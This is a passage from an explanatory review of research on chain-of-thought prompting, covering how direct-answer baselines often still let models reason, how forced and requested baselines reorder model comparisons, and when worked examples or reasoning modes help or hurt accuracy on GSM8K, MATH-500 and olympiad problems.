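Chain-of-thought prompting can also make models less accurate, at least on one narrow kind of task. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on artificial grammars, where the task is to pick up hidden rules from examples. With chain-of-thought prompting, the stronger models lost more accuracy than a small Llama model did.

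In a 2025 Wharton School report subtitled *The decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting*, Meincke and colleagues ran each question 25 times. Asking for steps helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. These results are useful for deciding how to word a prompt. They are weaker evidence about the value of reasoning, because many models now write out steps without being asked, so their ordinary answers include reasoning too.

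### Direct answers that are not direct

In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons with a direct answer, nothing stopped the model from reasoning before it gave that answer.

They tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion weights with their reasoning modes off, using three kinds of prompt:

- With chain-of-thought prompting, the model had to reason step by step before answering.
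- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the experimenters wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, opening the box that holds the final answer. The model could then add at most 16 tokens, enough for a number but not for a solution.

On average, the models went past 16 tokens on 43% of the requested answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 questions, and on 32% of those to BIG-Bench Hard questions. Individual models ranged from almost never doing so to doing so every time. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models answered at length a third of the time.

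A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Another language model checked a sample and found a step towards the solution in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Answers of up to 16 tokens almost never contained a step towards the solution.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36 models in the study. The table gives its accuracy on 100 questions from each test, again with its reasoning mode off.

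| Test | Forced answer | Requested answer | Steps | Requested answers over 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.9% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 39% |

In a larger run on 398 MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher when it reasoned in steps than when it was asked for just the answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to give just the answer. When asked for just the answer, it still responded at length on 79% of the problems. If those long responses are about as accurate as a chain of thought, and the short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then steps can help only on the remaining 21%. The expected gain is then 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured.

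Even 16.0 points may understate what written reasoning does for new problems, because memorised answers to MATH can raise a model's forced score.

### How the baseline reorders models

Reasoning in the baseline matters more because it reduces some models' gains much more than others'. Suppose two hypothetical models both score 80% with steps. Model X scores 30% when forced to answer directly but 70% when merely asked to, because it usually reasons anyway. Model Y answers directly in both cases and scores 50%. Steps then add 30 points for Y with either baseline, but for X they add 50 points over forced answers and only 10 over requested ones.

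Ariel and colleagues checked every pair of models for such reversals. Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of the pairs on every test, from 18% for BIG-Bench Hard to 20% for GSM8K and 21% for MATH-500. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

The requested baseline also depends on the prompt's exact wording. Rewording the one sentence that asks for a final answer reversed 13% of the pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline.

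This casts doubt on some older claims about which models benefit, including the claim that larger models gain more from writing out steps. The researchers tested this claim on eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes.

| Test | Series in which the gain rose with size, requested baseline | Same, forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
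| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, the claim looks well supported under one baseline but no better than chance under the other. The claim that reasoning steps hurt the smallest models rarely held under either baseline, since the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series on any test. That claim described the models of 2022 fairly well, but most small models now train on far more text containing worked solutions.

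Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that older and smaller models benefit most also rests on comparing prompts that request reasoning with prompts that don't request it but still allow it. This comparison understates the gain for models that reason without being asked, so newer models may seem to need written steps less than they do.

The original 2022 comparisons are probably less affected, because Wei and colleagues' direct-answer prompts included example questions followed only by their answers. In the new study, five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they work almost like a forced baseline.

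Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can also change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones, although it rarely wrote any working. Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning perfectly, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team that will ask its model for short answers should measure the gain against short answers requested the same way.

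It is also becoming harder to make a model answer without reasoning first. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### When worked examples get in the way

If a model already writes out steps, worked examples may interfere with its usual way of solving problems. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K with three models from 2024. These were Mathstral (7 billion weights), which has special training in mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

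| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from GSM8K, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own worked solutions as examples, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The sentence "Let's think step by step" added 30 points to GPT-3's GSM8K score in 2022. Here it added 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 gained 14.1 points, partly because without the sentence it sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. In one problem about mixing drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct total of 15 in its explanation, and then went back to 16.

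Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Using the model's own solutions as examples did not cause such a drop, which supports the view of Pushkin and colleagues that copying an unfamiliar style distracts the model. Qwen2.5's best score with dataset examples was 87.6%, a loss of only 1 point, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives that best score as 83.4%, which makes the loss look like 5 points.

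The way a program reads the answers can affect a model's score more than the prompt does. With one worked example, the same Qwen2.5 solutions scored 3.0% when the program looked for an answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model to state its answer as a number. Adding more examples seemed to raise the first score a lot, mostly because the model learned where to put its answer.

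These are small models, and GSM8K is an easy test by current standards, but DeepSeek reports the same problem with a far larger model. Few-shot prompts consistently made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate, so the company advises users to state the problem directly and specify the format they want.

### Little gain from the prompt, much from the reasoning

For some models, the evidence supports the claim that chain-of-thought prompting adds little. A request to reason adds little when the model would have reasoned anyway. The evidence does not support the broader claim that written reasoning itself adds little. To test that claim, an experimenter has to stop the model from reasoning.

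Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tried to make six models answer without reasoning. With the reasoning mode switched off, nearly every reply on GSM8K and MATH still contained visible reasoning. A strict instruction to answer directly lowered that share to 62%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely.

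For four of the models, the researchers also started the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off | Answer already started |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The 51-point drop in mathematics somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning, because Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer box, even if the model left it empty or corrected itself later. Still, a drop this large would be hard to explain by formatting alone. It also shows that the label "reasoning off" can be misleading, since most of the 83.8% came from models that were still reasoning in their ordinary replies.

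Ariel and colleagues also report results for eight models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Seven of the models are from Qwen. The first three rows of the table show results with the mode off.

| How the model answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Requested answer | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Request for steps | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Built-in reasoning mode on | 84.6% | 85.5% |

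Asking for steps raised accuracy by more than 35 points over asking for the answer alone, so the old prompt can still have a large effect on a recent model. Whether the steps came from the prompt or from the built-in mode made little difference. The mode scored lower mostly because a length limit cut off more than a tenth of its solutions. But a user who types in a problem without asking for steps may already get most of the benefit of asking, because all the models in the main group answered GSM8K questions at length when the prompt neither asked for working nor discouraged it.

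On harder problems, trained reasoning matters much more than asking the model to reason step by step. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They tested it with its reasoning mode on and off, each with and without an instruction to solve the problem step by step, at four temperatures.

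Grok-4.1 solved between 54% and 56% of the problems with the mode on, averaged over the two prompts, and between 4% and 9% with it off. With the mode on, the instruction raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by at most 7.7 points. That is three of the 39 problems, each answered once, so the difference could easily be chance.

Their totals also show that the instruction could not replace the reasoning mode. With the mode off, the two prompts together produced at most 7 correct answers at any temperature, so the model solved at most 18% of the problems when asked for steps. With the mode on, it solved at least half of them under either prompt.
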